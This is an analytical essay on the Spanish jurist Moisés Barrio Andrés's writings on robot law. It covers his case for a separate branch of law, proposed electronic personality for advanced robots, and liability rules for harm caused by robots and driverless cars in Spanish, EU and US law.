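# Moisés Barrio Andrés on robot law and the regulation of AI in Spain and the European Union

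## Barrio's career, main books and case for a separate law of robots

Moisés Barrio Andrés is a Spanish jurist who writes on the law of digital technology, especially robots and artificial intelligence. Barrio is a Letrado, or career legal counsel, of the Consejo de Estado, the Spanish government's supreme advisory body, which gives legal opinions on draft laws and regulations. Throughout these writings, Barrio argues that robots need their own branch of law, which Barrio calls *Derecho de los Robots*, or robot law, and that the law could give the most advanced robots a limited legal personality. Barrio also argues that compensation for harm caused by robots should depend less on proof that somebody was careless, and that regulators should treat an AI system according to the risk it poses.

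Barrio has long combined his work at the Consejo with teaching. In *Robótica, inteligencia artificial y Derecho* (Barrio Andrés, 2018), a paper for the Madrid think tank Real Instituto Elcano, he describes himself as a doctor of law, professor of digital law, arbitrator and practising lawyer. In *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica* ("On the Robotic Person Again") (Barrio Andrés, 2024), he describes himself as director of the postgraduate course in legal technology and digital transformation at the Escuela de Práctica Jurídica, the school of legal practice of Madrid's Complutense University. In *Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots* ("Current Issues in Robot Law") (Barrio Andrés, 2024), he adds that he is an adviser on digital regulation.

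Barrio worked on internet law before he turned to robots. In *Reseña*, a review of Barrio's robot book, Caballero Trenado (2019) treats two earlier monographs as groundwork for it, one on the foundations of internet law (2017) and one on the internet of things (2018). Barrio also wrote a general textbook, *Manual de Derecho digital*, and directed *Legal Tech*, a collective volume on technology in lawyers' work. Two volumes on the EU AI Act followed in 2024. In the internet books, Barrio had already argued that internet law deserved to be its own discipline, and his case for robot law borrows a good deal from that argument.

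### The book and its reception

For *Derecho de los Robots*, Barrio Andrés (2018) brought together ten authors, who each wrote a chapter. Few of them were academics by trade. Antonio González Estévez of Spain's public insurance consortium, who reviewed the book in Consorseguros' *La robótica y el derecho*, listed their fields as legal practice, the prosecution service, the notariat, the labour and tax inspectorates, medicine, physiotherapy and electronic engineering. A. Michael Froomkin, an American law professor and one of the best-known scholars in the field, wrote the prologue.

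The book opens with a chapter by Juan García-Prieto Cuesta on what a robot is and one by Barrio on the move from internet law to robot law. Ana María Aransay Alejandre then reviews earlier proposals for regulation, mainly the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that raised the idea of an electronic person. The remaining chapters each cover an existing field: civil liability, criminal law, employment, tax, legal practice, health care and ethics.

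The contributors disagree about how much new law is needed. Juan Gómez-Riesco, writing on civil liability, thinks it is hard for now to recognise robots as persons and, according to Caballero Trenado, concludes that one of the existing systems in the law of damages will have to cover the harm they cause. Elena Domínguez would delay any reform of the criminal code until civil and administrative legislation has laid the groundwork. Mario Segura warns that a tax on robots would tax capital twice. Roberto García Portero, writing on hospitals, asks for a purpose-built framework with its own liability regime and controls on the robots' algorithms. In a chapter on lawyers written in 2018, well before chatbots could draft a passable contract, Darío López Rincón claims that the legal profession is the hardest occupation to replace.

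Both reviews were positive. Caballero Trenado, who teaches law and new technologies at the Universidad Internacional de La Rioja, called the book indispensable and the first of its kind in Spanish. The review in Consorseguros ended by urging legislators to act as fast as possible. Neither reviewer questioned the claim most open to doubt in the book, that a new branch of law is needed.

A second edition came out in November 2019 with the same ten authors and one new chapter, evidently the one on general principles, which does not appear in the 2018 table of contents. Barrio tries hardest in that chapter to give the field some legal content of its own.

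### The argument for a new branch

In the Elcano paper, Barrio considers three options: lawyers could apply the existing rules to robots as they stand, rewrite those rules in more general terms so that they also cover robots, or build a separate discipline. He chooses the separate discipline because, he argues, existing regulation does not provide for machines that modify their own code and reach solutions no human foresaw. This is a fair argument against leaving the rules alone but a much weaker one against rewriting them in general terms, and he offers no other in the paper.

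Barrio starts his case by defining a robot, in the strict sense, as a mechanical object that perceives its surroundings, processes what it perceives and then acts on the world. Engineers call this the sense-think-act paradigm, and Barrio credits the formula to Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier. Sensors detect changes, processors running AI determine a response, and actuators carry it out. A driverless car counts as a robot because it does all three by itself. A laptop with a camera doesn't, because it senses and processes but does nothing physical. A remote-controlled car with a camera senses and moves, but it isn't a robot either because a person drives it.

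Barrio adopts the American law professor Ryan Calo's idea that three properties set robots apart from earlier technology: embodiment, unpredictability and social impact. Each is supposed to create problems for some existing body of law.

Robots have bodies, so they can injure people and damage property. Barrio argues that digital law developed around data and mostly addresses economic loss. It also gives intermediaries broad protection from liability. Under section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, a social network is not liable for a user's fraud, and the EU's Digital Services Act also contains exemptions. Barrio thinks no such exemption could protect the maker of a robotic platform that injures someone.

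The case for a separate law of robots rests mostly on unpredictability, which Calo calls emergent behaviour. An advanced system adapts to circumstances and learns from what it has done, so it may produce a solution no engineer would have found, or an erratic one. Criminal law is concerned with intent, and civil law with due care. Barrio calls these deeply human concepts and finds them absent where engineers have designed a system to be unpredictable. Responsibility is also hard to assign because the owner, the user, the distributor, the hardware manufacturer, the designer of the operating system and the programmer may each have contributed to an accident, and an update from the cloud may have changed the machine's behaviour overnight without the user's knowledge. The Elcano paper sorts the resulting dangers into autonomy risk (the system decides for itself), association risk (people and machines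 work closely together) and network risk (systems depend on other systems in the cloud).

I give the point about human concepts less weight than Barrio does, because a company's decision to release an unpredictable machine is a human one, and a court can ask whether it was careless.

 

Social impact refers to how people treat robots. In experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn, participants saw humanlike robots as neither alive nor objects, and tended to credit them with mental states. Kahn suggested that robots may belong to a new category of being. Barrio takes the finding as a reason to reconsider what legal status robots should have.

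Even if all three properties hold, Barrio still has to show that they belong together in one discipline. According to Consorseguros's summary of the 2018 chapter, he gives two reasons: the many applications all come out of a single sector of research and innovation, and that sector is a growing, strategic market with large social effects, which needs regulation. Plenty of industries would meet this rather low standard.

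The comparison with labour law and environmental law is more promising. Both are now established branches of law, and Barrio expects robot law to become one too. However, the Elcano paper mentions the parallel only in passing, and the parallel has a weakness. Most of labour law's rules depend on one central relationship, between employer and worker. Robots are used in surgery, traffic, warehouses and war, and it is not obvious that a surgeon's robot and a delivery drone share any legal relationship.

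Barrio proposes a new branch of law, robot law, that adapts the general law already in force and creates new law only as far as necessary, as the United States has begun to do for domestic drones and driverless cars. The proposal is easy to accept because it is modest, but it leaves open how much new law there will be. If adaptation is enough nearly everywhere, robot law will be little more than a useful heading for a course or a handbook.

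### The general principles of 2019

Barrio answers that worry with general principles. In *Derecho de los Robots*, Barrio Andrés (2019) describes them as the guiding ideas that inspire and organise the rules of the field and help to fill its gaps. No legislature has codified robot law, so interpreters cannot draw its basic rules from a code. Barrio also cites the jurist José Luis Piñar Mañas, who holds that the newest and most specific subjects most need principles, because detailed rules go out of date before anyone has fully applied them.

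The principles include four that Sarrión Esteve (2025), in *Derecho europeo de la ciencia y la tecnología en la era digital*, sets out:

- *Indemnidad*: robots must not harm human beings, and designers must build in that protection by default.
- Exclusion of care by a robot, chiefly in personal assistance.
- Protection of human liberty, within the limits that the safety of third parties requires.
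- Protection of privacy.

They have a clear forerunner. In 2016 Nathalie Nevejans wrote a study for the European Parliament, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, which proposes the same four in the same order. Nevejans's explanations help with the terser entries. An elderly person may refuse to let a robot feed them even if it would do them no harm, because overriding the refusal would offend their dignity, and a care robot needs the patient's consent beforehand. A robot should obey a person's orders, warn them if an order is dangerous, and refuse outright if it endangers others. The person behind the robot, and never the machine, answers for a breach of privacy. Nevejans offered all this as ethics for the people who design, make and use robots. Barrio presents the principles as law. (The same study firmly opposes legal personality for robots, a question on which Barrio takes the other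 side.)

Barrio's derivation of the principle of *indemnidad* shows how he moves from ethics to law. The idea appears in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and again in a draft robot ethics charter that South Korea sponsored in 2007. Barrio considers neither a sufficient basis for a legal principle. He argues that law cannot rest on a novel, and that an ethical norm binds only the conscience, so breaking it has at most moral or religious consequences.

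Barrio argues that protection from robots must rest on human dignity, which he considers the source of every principle that protects people against violations of their person. Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares dignity inviolable and requires that it be respected and protected. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention dignity, but the Strasbourg court held in *SW v. United Kingdom* (1995) that it belongs to the very essence of the Convention, and in *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002) tied it to the right to life and the ban on inhuman treatment. The EU's Court of Justice has made dignity a general principle of Union law. Nevejans's study makes the same argument as Barrio and relies on the same two judgments.

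Barrio then borrows a rule from biomedicine. The Oviedo Convention of 1997 places the interests and welfare of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. Barrio applies this rule to robotics, where it would be tempting to put the market's interest first.

The legal reasoning mostly works, but it is not enough to justify a new branch of law. Dignity protects people from careless drivers and badly made ladders as much as from robots, so the principle does not distinguish robots from other sources of harm. Someone also has to set an acceptable level of risk, which the principle does not do. A ban on *any* harm, taken literally, would keep every surgical robot and driverless car out of use, including those that injure fewer people than human surgeons and drivers do.

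### Whether "robot" still marks out a subject

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, objects to the theory's focus on embodiment. According to Barrio, Balkin argues that this focus makes lawyers overlook software that does comparable damage without a body. A self-learning program can turn off the heating in a house, unlock its doors or call the police. Other programs trade shares, defame people, defraud them or seduce them. These effects are physical, economic and emotional, and a legal category limited to robots with bodies would cover only some of them.

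Barrio agrees with Balkin and adds the example of avatars in virtual worlds, which have no bodies but can affect people outside those worlds. Barrio therefore asks for both robots and AI systems to have black boxes like those in aircraft, so that after an incident investigators can establish what happened.

Barrio also grants that social impact is not peculiar to robots, since people grow attached to programs that talk, as the man in Spike Jonze's film *Her* does. Software can be unpredictable too, so none of Calo's three properties separates a robot from an AI system any longer. Barrio accepts this and predicts that the two will merge into a single category. The analogy is the telephone, once a separate service and now one of many that run over the internet. If robots follow the same path, they will be absorbed into the category of AI, and the field of robot law will need a different name.

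Barrio's definitions have also become broader. In *Cuestiones actuales*, he defines a robot as any device that can affect the outside world in response to a trigger it detects. This covers share-trading programs, missile defences and, as he points out, even a programmable room thermostat. He then sets simple devices aside because existing law already deals with them. Product-safety law covers the thermostat, and workplace-safety and liability rules cover the robot on an assembly line. Because the definition of "robot" excludes so little, a device's autonomy determines whether he thinks it needs separate rules.

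Neil Richards and William Smart raise a different objection. In a passage that Barrio quotes, they argue that robots are tools and will remain so for many years, more sophisticated than a hammer or a power drill but essentially the same. Barrio takes this as the starting point for present law, which generally treats robots as movable property. Tools can still warrant their own law, however. Cars have a large body of traffic law because of the harm they can do to people. Barrio replies in *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica* that the more autonomous a robot becomes, the harder it is to treat it as a mere instrument of its maker, owner or user. That seems right as a description of the difficulty in court, but the argument again concerns autonomy, so it applies to AI in general.

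The best defence of robot law as a field does not depend on robots having bodies. In the 2018 chapter, as Consorseguros reports it, Barrio said the field covers two questions: how to distribute the rights and responsibilities that arise from the actions of non-human beings, and what happens socially when robots and AI systems replace people. Balkin's objection undermines neither question, and both apply as much to a trading program as to a surgical robot. Together they do define a field, but that field is the law of autonomous systems. Robots in the everyday sense raise a narrower set of problems about machines that move among people and can injure them. *Cuestiones actuales* concentrates on one such machine, the driverless car.

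## Whether advanced robots should have legal personality

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to propose civil-law rules on robots. In paragraph 59 it asked the Commission to study six possible ways to decide who should pay when a robot causes damage. The last was to create, "in the long run", a specific legal status for robots, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones would be electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament thought the status might also suit robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

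Parliament reasoned that, under the existing rules, a victim can recover damages when the robot's act can be traced to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. If the robot decides for itself, there may be no such human. But Parliament only asked for a study, and paragraph 56 of its resolution said that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Barrio Andrés makes the request sound firmer than it was, both in the Elcano paper and in *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica*, by listing the creation of an electronic person among the resolution's main lines of work for legislators and omitting paragraph 56.

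In response, Nathalie Nevejans, whose study for Parliament had already opposed the idea, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018. It had 156 signatures when Gizmodo reported on it and 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post by one of the signatories. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quoted the signatories as calling the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

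In the full text, which appears in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories first deny that liability for damage by self-learning robots would be impossible to prove. They blame this belief on science fiction, sensational press releases and a shallow understanding of unpredictability. They then consider the legal models a legislator might copy. If a robot were a person in the way a human being is, it would have rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The company model would not work either, because a company has human beings who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. A trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, would still need a human trustee.

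The Commission never took up the idea. In October 2020 Parliament itself abandoned it, stating in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Núñez Zorrilla (2018), a civil-law professor in Barcelona, had already described a shift in the EU towards treating advanced AI as a thing rather than a person.

### What Barrio proposes

Barrio set out his own version in a 2018 article, *Hacia una personalidad electrónica para los robots* ("Towards an Electronic Personality for Robots"). He restated it six years later in *De Nuevo*, where he calls himself one of the few authors to defend the idea. The proposal covers robots with bodies and also software that shows some autonomy and interacts with people. It can extend to acts that a human and a machine carry out together. Barrio reserves the status for the most advanced systems and describes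 it as a category halfway between a person and a thing.

Barrio Andrés writes that advanced robots would have, at a minimum, obligations and some kind of legal personality. A fuller version of this status would also let them enter into legal relations, take part in court proceedings in their own name and hold rights, mainly property rights. He says he is not proposing to give robots the same rights as humans.

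With legal personality, each robot would receive a unique identifier when it goes on the market, have its details entered in a register, and carry insurance for damage to third parties. Barrio leaves open who would pay for the insurance, but says this choice would determine who bears the cost of the harm. He also thinks personality could help with taxing robots, through what he calls an automation tax, and could let them hold intellectual property as authors.

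Authorship looks like the least promising of these uses. In *Cuestiones actuales*, Barrio Andrés reports that the first Spanish and EU rulings refuse to recognise a robot or an AI system as the holder of a copyright or patent, even where it generated the work or invention. The EU's Court of Justice limits copyright to original works, which must reflect the author's own intellectual creation. Barrio Andrés contrasts these rulings with a Chinese court's decision to give copyright protection to a text written by AI. That decision offers little support for creating an electronic person, because a court can protect a text without making the machine its owner.

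A bigger difficulty is deciding which robots would qualify. Barrio gives no test for "the most advanced" robots, and Parliament's definition of autonomy, the ability to take and carry out decisions independently of external control or influence, is hard to apply. RENFORCE Blog points out that even the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation with a few fixed rules, could count as "taking decisions". Two participants in the Utrecht University seminar that the post describes said that people could still trace the human contribution to a robot's actions. Another, Sybe de Vries, questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status.

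Barrio could answer the threshold problem by making registration decisive, so that a robot becomes a person only when its details enter the register. Courts would then not have to measure a robot's autonomy. But someone would still have to decide which robots may register, and *De Nuevo* doesn't specify who or on what criteria.

### The argument from companies, animals and a lagoon

Barrio bases his case on the claim that legal personality is a technical device that legislators can grant to whatever they find useful. He starts with Rome, where only free citizens under nobody else's authority were full persons and slaves were classed as things. Enlightenment philosophers, above all Kant, made every human being a person. Nineteenth-century jurists then had to explain how a company could also be a person.

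Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that human beings are the only real persons and that companies are fictions of the legislator, who alone sets the conditions under which they exist. Otto von Gierke replied that a corporation is real, with a will of its own that is more than the sum of its members' wills. In the twentieth century Hans Kelsen went further than Savigny, arguing that even the natural person is a construct, a bundle of duties and rights that legal rules assign to a human being.

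Not all of these theories help Barrio. Under Savigny's and Kelsen's theories, a legislature is free to create an electronic person. Gierke, however, sees a corporation as human beings who have organised themselves for a common purpose, and a robot has nothing equivalent. Barrio also departs from Kelsen by concluding that human beings have personality simply because they are human, before any law, whereas companies have it for practical reasons. His argument about robots depends only on the claim about companies.

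Barrio observes in *Cuestiones actuales* that nobody seriously thinks a company is alive, but people accept the fiction of its personality because it is useful. It allows a company to do business in its own name and limits what its shareholders can lose. Jurists resisted the idea at first and later extended it. By the end of the twentieth century they were debating whether companies could commit crimes, and many countries now punish companies directly, despite the old maxim that a company cannot be guilty. Barrio thinks legal personality for robots could also go from being rejected to being accepted.

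Barrio then gives examples from outside business. The constitutions of Bolivia and Ecuador give rights to Mother Earth, and New Zealand has made a river a legal person. In Spain, Law 19/2022 gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a lagoon, and its basin. Since a 2021 reform, the Spanish Civil Code has also described animals as sentient living beings, to which property rules apply only as far as they are compatible with the animals' nature. Barrio concludes that if legislators can do this, nothing prevents them from recognising an autonomous robot as a legal person.

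Barrio Andrés is right that the law could grant robots personality, and even opponents concede this. García Sánchez (2020), in *Inteligencia artificial y oportunidad de creación de una personalidad electrónica*, cites two examples. Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec accept that a legislature could make autonomous machines legally responsible, but expect that the rule would not be applied in practice. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that a machine could be a legal person, but consider this morally unnecessary and legally troublesome.

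Analogies are less helpful in deciding whether a legislature *should* grant robots legal personality. Spain's parliament gave the Mar Menor rights so that people could protect it, and nobody expects the lagoon to pay compensation. The reform on animals is based on their sentience but does not make them persons. Companies are the closest comparison because they owe debts and are liable for harm, but García Sánchez notes that they have no bodies and act only through representatives, while a robot can act on its surroundings directly. Her position is nevertheless close to Barrio's, as she favours an intermediate category for future robots with human-like general intelligence. Avila Negri's *Robot as Legal Person* is more critical and warns of the risks of using the corporation as a model.

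Barrio's comparisons with slavery and with the position of married women are much weaker. He notes that married women in Spain could not perform legal acts without their husbands' consent until a law of 2 May 1975. He infers from this that legal status varies with time and culture, and that the same holds for robots. He adds that recognising a robot as a person seems no more anomalous than treating a human being as a thing, as slave societies did.

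The historical point is sound, but it doesn't apply to artefacts. Slavery and the rules on married women were wrong because they denied legal status to people who already had a claim to it, as Barrio's own account of human personality implies. A robot has no such claim, on his account or anyone's in this debate, so a legislature that leaves it as property does it no injustice. The comparison also fits poorly with the rest of his case, in which an electronic person is a tool for handling liability, trade and tax. Slavery is also a poor standard for judging whether a legal rule is odd. If anything, Roman practice counts against him on the practical question. When a slave injured somebody, the owner had to pay compensation or hand the slave over, so the victim had a remedy without anyone treating the slave as a person.

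### Protecting robots because people respond to them

Another argument starts from how people treat robots. According to Barrio, participants in Peter Kahn's experiments behaved towards humanlike robots in ways that would be unthinkable with an ordinary object. Other researchers he cites found that people assign robots a gender based on their function and observe social habits such as courtesy and reciprocity towards them.

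In Barrio's account, the American researcher Kate Darling responds to this tendency by asking whether legislators should give social robots limited rights, or at least forbid people to abuse them. She argues that a society may not want to tolerate cruelty towards something its members regard as almost human, and that watching such cruelty can cause people pain. These reasons apply even if robots feel nothing. She draws a parallel with animal protection.

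Barrio extends the argument using the work of Wesley Hohfeld, the American legal theorist who paired each right with somebody else's duty. If people have a duty not to harm a robot, Barrio writes, then the robot has a right that they not harm it. This only follows if people owe the duty *to the robot*. Legislators often forbid people to damage things such as historic buildings without giving those things rights, because people owe the duty to the public. Darling's concern, as Barrio reports it, is the effect of cruelty on people and on society, which also suggests a duty to the public.

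Jack Balkin's account of the same behaviour also points towards narrow rules. Balkin thinks people rarely mistake robots for living things, but treat them as substitutes for animals or human beings only in certain settings and for certain purposes. That would support a ban on torturing lifelike robots, but not giving robots property rights or a place in court.

However, a law that encouraged people to think of a robot as *somebody* could worsen two problems that Barrio describes. The first is that companies could exploit people's attachment to a robot companion by charging for upgrades, slipping advertisements into its conversation or using it to draw out personal information. He is especially worried about children. He also reports that the more human a robot looks, the more willing people are to let it share the blame when something goes wrong.

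### Whether the law needs an electronic person

Barrio acknowledges that most jurists in Spain and elsewhere regard a robot as an object. They see no need to complicate the law when the rules on damages already achieve the same result, provided legislators correctly define who must pay. Méndez Serrano (2024) makes the same objection in *Derechos fundamentales y personalidad jurídica de los robots*. She asks whether the supposed gaps in the law are real, and suspects that a distorted idea of AI has persuaded people that robots must become legal subjects. She thinks the law is very probably already sufficient, and that lawyers only need to clarify how it applies.

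The obvious practical problem is how a robot would pay damages. A robot owns nothing unless someone gives it assets or lets it keep what it earns, so anyone who wins a judgment against it can collect only what others have set aside. Barrio's answer is compulsory insurance. This is reasonable, since a new company also has only what its founders put in, but a human being or a company still pays in the end.

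Critics also fear that electronic personhood would shield the people responsible for a robot from liability. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, opposed any legal status for robots because of what it called an unacceptable moral hazard. As García Sánchez summarises its opinion, liability rules give the people who would have to pay a reason to prevent harm, and that reason could disappear if liability passed to the machine. The committee rejected the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for them. That is too strong, since limited liability exists so that shareholders need not pay all of a company's debts. But the concern about incentives still holds, and Gizmodo raised it too, asking whether manufacturers and owners would be absolved.

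Barrio discusses a robot, programmed to place random orders on the dark web, that bought ecstasy pills for its owner. He asks whether a person can be guilty of a purchase they neither intended nor foresaw. If the robot were a legal person, the owner could also argue that the robot was the buyer. It is hard to see what the public would gain from that defence.

Barrio replies to the critics from the premise that a robot must have personality before it can be liable. That is true, but it matters only if there is a reason to make the robot liable. His reason is that the responsible human is harder to identify when robots are more autonomous. The register and insurance he proposes would deal with much of that difficulty, and neither requires personality.

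The European Parliament listed compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register as separate options before it listed electronic personality. Makers, programmers, owners and users could limit their liability by paying into a fund or jointly taking out insurance. Anyone dealing with a robot could use its registration number to find out who had contributed to its fund and the limit on what the fund would pay for property damage. Parliament compared the insurance to that for cars, which have registration numbers and compulsory cover but are not legal persons.

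Legal personality would give the victim a single defendant, identified by a number, so they wouldn't have to search through a long chain of manufacturers and programmers. A right to claim directly from the insurer would do the same. Barrio's case for personality is somewhat stronger in commerce. Parliament was already concerned in 2017 about machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, and a robot with its own assets would give the other party something definite to claim against. But an owner who wants to set assets aside for a robot's business can form a company and have it run the robot.

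The strongest argument left for Barrio is that an electronic person with compulsory insurance might protect creditors better than a company with almost no capital. That may well be right, but he would have to show that it also works better than requiring the company to insure, and he doesn't attempt that comparison.

### The later and more cautious text

*Cuestiones actuales*, which appeared later in 2024 in the journal *Teoría y Derecho*, seems at first to take much of this back. There Barrio Andrés calls the legal personification of robots or AI a remote possibility for the time being. He thinks it unlikely that, within the next decade, machines will reach the self-awareness and sentience that people associate with a legitimate claim to a person's rights. The one significant exception he knows to the treatment of robots as property is Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid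 robot, in 2017. (Albania's presentation of an AI system called Diella as a government minister in 2025 is a later curiosity of the same sort.)

The two texts are compatible if they concern different kinds of personality. The kind Barrio considers remote is a status that robots would deserve because of what they are. The electronic person of *De Nuevo* is a fiction that legislators would adopt because it is useful. It does not require robots to be conscious, just as company law does not require companies to be. Barrio defends that fiction again in *Cuestiones actuales*, two paragraphs after the remark about remoteness, and refers the reader back to *De Nuevo*. Even in *De Nuevo*, he had called the new category a medium-term solution.

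His emphasis changed, however. In *De Nuevo* he treats Darling's argument as a minority view and bases his case on the comparison with companies. In *Cuestiones actuales* he calls protection based on people's empathy the more plausible way for robots to acquire rights, and notes that scholars disagree on whether robots could hold rights as companies do.

He also conflates the two kinds of personality at one point. He says that machines are unlikely to become conscious soon, and warns that this obstacle may make it difficult to compensate victims and impossible to forbid the use of robots for certain purposes, such as paedophilia. A machine's lack of consciousness prevents neither. The fiction he defends would not require consciousness, and insurance can compensate victims without the fiction. Legislators can also ban uses of objects without making those objects legal persons, and in *De Nuevo*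 Barrio describes the EU AI Act as prohibiting AI systems that create unacceptable risks.

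## Who should pay when a robot or AI system causes harm

If the law goes on treating robots as property, some person or company has to pay for the harm they do. In *Cuestiones actuales*, Barrio Andrés accepts that ordinary liability rules can often be used to hold someone responsible for setting the robot in motion, overlooking a foreseeable fault or neglecting a duty to supervise. These rules are harder to apply to robots that learn, because their behaviour is unpredictable, and Barrio Andrés expects it to become more so as they deal more with people.

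It is hard to blame the designer or operator of a robot that learns. The robot may need that ability for complex tasks, so a designer who includes it has not obviously done anything wrong, and an operator may have no warning before the robot does something new. In *De Nuevo*, Barrio Andrés adds, drawing on Andreas Matthias and Erica Palmerini, that the people who build and run a complex system have overlapping tasks, and that someone who contributes one part often has no control over the whole and may not understand how it works. So the victim struggles to prove both fault (that somebody was careless) and causation (that this person's act led to the injury). Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to show whose act or product did the damage.

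### Blaming the supervisor

One common safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who watches the robot and can step in. Barrio thinks the law should perhaps require one wherever a robot can do significant harm, because machines that react very fast can also make mistakes just as quickly. He concedes that waiting for a human may make the response too slow.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls another danger the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a badly designed system, the human supervisor absorbs the blame, including legal blame, for a failure they had no real chance to prevent. Barrio gives the example of a security guard who oversees many surveillance robots. The work is repetitive and dull, and the guard cannot watch every machine and has no time to assess the facts in a crisis.

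Cars raise the same problem. At level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, the car drives itself but returns control to the human when it meets something it can't handle. Barrio says people in such cars are already notoriously inattentive. At level 4 the car returns control less often, so they will be even less ready to take over. If passengers never have control, he thinks it would be absurd to make them insure everyone else against the car's mistakes.

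A court that applied the fault rule properly would find the guard not at fault, since nobody is careless for failing to do the impossible. Elish is therefore warning about how people use the rule. A claimant has to show that a human was careless, and the supervisor is the easiest person to accuse. A law that requires a human in the loop ensures that there is always such a person. Barrio doesn't address this tension between his safeguard and her warning.

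### Recorders, insurance and a common fund

Barrio calls for at least a wider system of product liability. He regards strict liability as the traditional solution, but thinks it probably needs adjusting for robots and may be unsuitable in criminal law.

He also wants the black boxes he proposes for robots and AI systems to log everything the system did and every order it received. This is probably his most practical proposal, and the EU has partly adopted it for cars. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires event data recorders in automated vehicles. But a log helps an injured person only if they can obtain it and pay an expert to read it. It may also show what a learning system did but not why.

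Barrio considers several kinds of insurance to provide compensation. Carmakers might include cover for passengers in the price of each car, partly to advertise its safety. He also approves of A. Michael Froomkin's idea of a general fund that manufacturers, users "or even all of us" would pay into through taxes or premiums. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would replace lawsuits over automated vehicles with an administrative compensation scheme, which Barrio thinks might one day extend to other robots.

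A compensation fund could pay victims quickly, without a long argument about whose code failed. But if every taxpayer contributes, the maker of a dangerous robot pays no more than the maker of a safe one. Charging manufacturers more if their robots cause more accidents would address this, but someone would then have to establish which manufacturer was responsible for each accident.

Barrio predicts that the law on road accidents will move from fault to strict liability or to "risk management", which places liability on whoever can best reduce the risk and deal with its consequences. Victims would then sue the company that built the vehicle or wrote its software.

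### Why the manufacturer should pay

Barrio gives an economic reason for making the manufacturer pay. When nobody meant any harm, the law usually aims to place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. This gives that party a reason to take precautions without discouraging useful activities more than necessary. For a fully autonomous vehicle, Barrio thinks that party is most plausibly the manufacturer, which made the hardware, designed or chose the software, and can best decide how much to spend on testing.

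He admits that the answer may depend on context. For example, a taxi company could also be liable because it chose which robot taxi to buy. The argument for holding the company liable is stronger than he suggests, because it also decides where and in what weather the cars run and how well to maintain them. But it can't rewrite the driving software, and it can bargain with the manufacturer over who bears the cost.

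Barrio also notes that self-driving cars might be more likely to hit pedestrians than to hurt their own passengers, which strengthens the case for making the manufacturer pay. Buyers care most about the safety of the people inside, so competition alone gives a carmaker too little reason to protect those outside. Making carmakers liable to pedestrians would give them that reason.

### Uncertainty in American and Spanish law

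One of three uncertainties Barrio finds in American law is whether a court should treat a robot as a product or a service. Someone who buys a car with its software can presumably rely on product liability law, but someone who hails a robot taxi has only bought a ride, so ordinary civil liability rules would apply. If a company sells the driving software separately and keeps updating it, the software looks like a service. If a car model runs on only one program, the car and the program look like a single product.

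The next uncertainty is what consumers expect. American states agree that the manufacturer and sellers are strictly liable when a factory error makes a product depart from its intended design, but they disagree about faulty designs. Under the consumer-expectations test, claimants can win by showing that the product did not perform as a user would reasonably expect, even if they can't say exactly what went wrong. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court declined to use the test for technical failures that people can't judge from ordinary experience. Barrio thinks a robot vacuum cleaner is familiar enough for the test, but doubts that self-driving software is.

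The result may also depend on which Restatement a state follows. The Restatements are the American Law Institute's summaries of case law, which courts may adopt. The second, from 1965, comes close to strict liability for design defects. The third requires claimants to show that the design's risks outweigh its value by presenting a safer alternative design that would not cost substantially more. Claimants need expensive experts to do this, and the defendant has all the information. Several state supreme courts have refused to follow the third Restatement because it shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct.

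Barrio asks who the "driver" of an autonomous vehicle is under Spanish law, and whether that person can be held responsible for an offence committed by the car, such as running a red light. He raises the question under the Civil Code, which requires people to pay for harm they cause through fault. But Spain's special law on traffic liability, Royal Legislative Decree 8/2004, already comes close to strict liability for injuries to people. The driver pays because driving creates a risk, whether or not anyone proves carelessness. The shift that Barrio predicts has therefore largely happened for Spanish road injuries, but Spain still has to decide who takes the driver's place.

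*Inteligencia artificial y derecho de daños* (Moreno Martínez and Femenía López, 2024) includes a chapter by Esther Monterroso Casado on who should pay. The candidates are the manufacturer, the operator or owner, and the vehicle's insurer, which might pay without anyone having to assign liability.

Barrio also relies on Martin Ebers, who writes about Germany. Ebers expects the keeper of the vehicle to bear most of the liability in practice, because fault is hard to prove against manufacturers. Barrio too quickly extends this conclusion to most EU countries, including Spain. The 1985 product liability directive doesn't require proof of fault, so the obstacle is proving a defect. And German law makes the keeper of a car strictly liable even if somebody else was driving, so the keeper can still be liable when a car has no driver, whereas the Spanish rule starts with the driver's liability.

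### A driverless taxi hits a pedestrian

Suppose a driverless taxi turns at a junction and breaks a pedestrian's leg on a crossing. A ride-hailing company owns the taxi. The carmaker built it, chose its software and sent it an update the night before.

Under the Civil Code, the pedestrian must prove her injury, somebody's carelessness and a causal link between the two. The passenger did nothing, the company can show that it serviced the car and installed the update on time, and the carmaker's engineers can say that this error never appeared in testing. She may well lose unless she finds evidence that somebody ignored a warning.

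The special traffic law would help her much more if it applied. She would only have to show that the driving injured her. The driver could avoid liability by proving that the accident was entirely her own fault or came from an outside force unconnected with the driving or the working of the vehicle, but a defect in the car would not excuse the driver. The company could answer, however, that there was no driver. A court might decide to treat the company as the driver, though the statute doesn't require it to.

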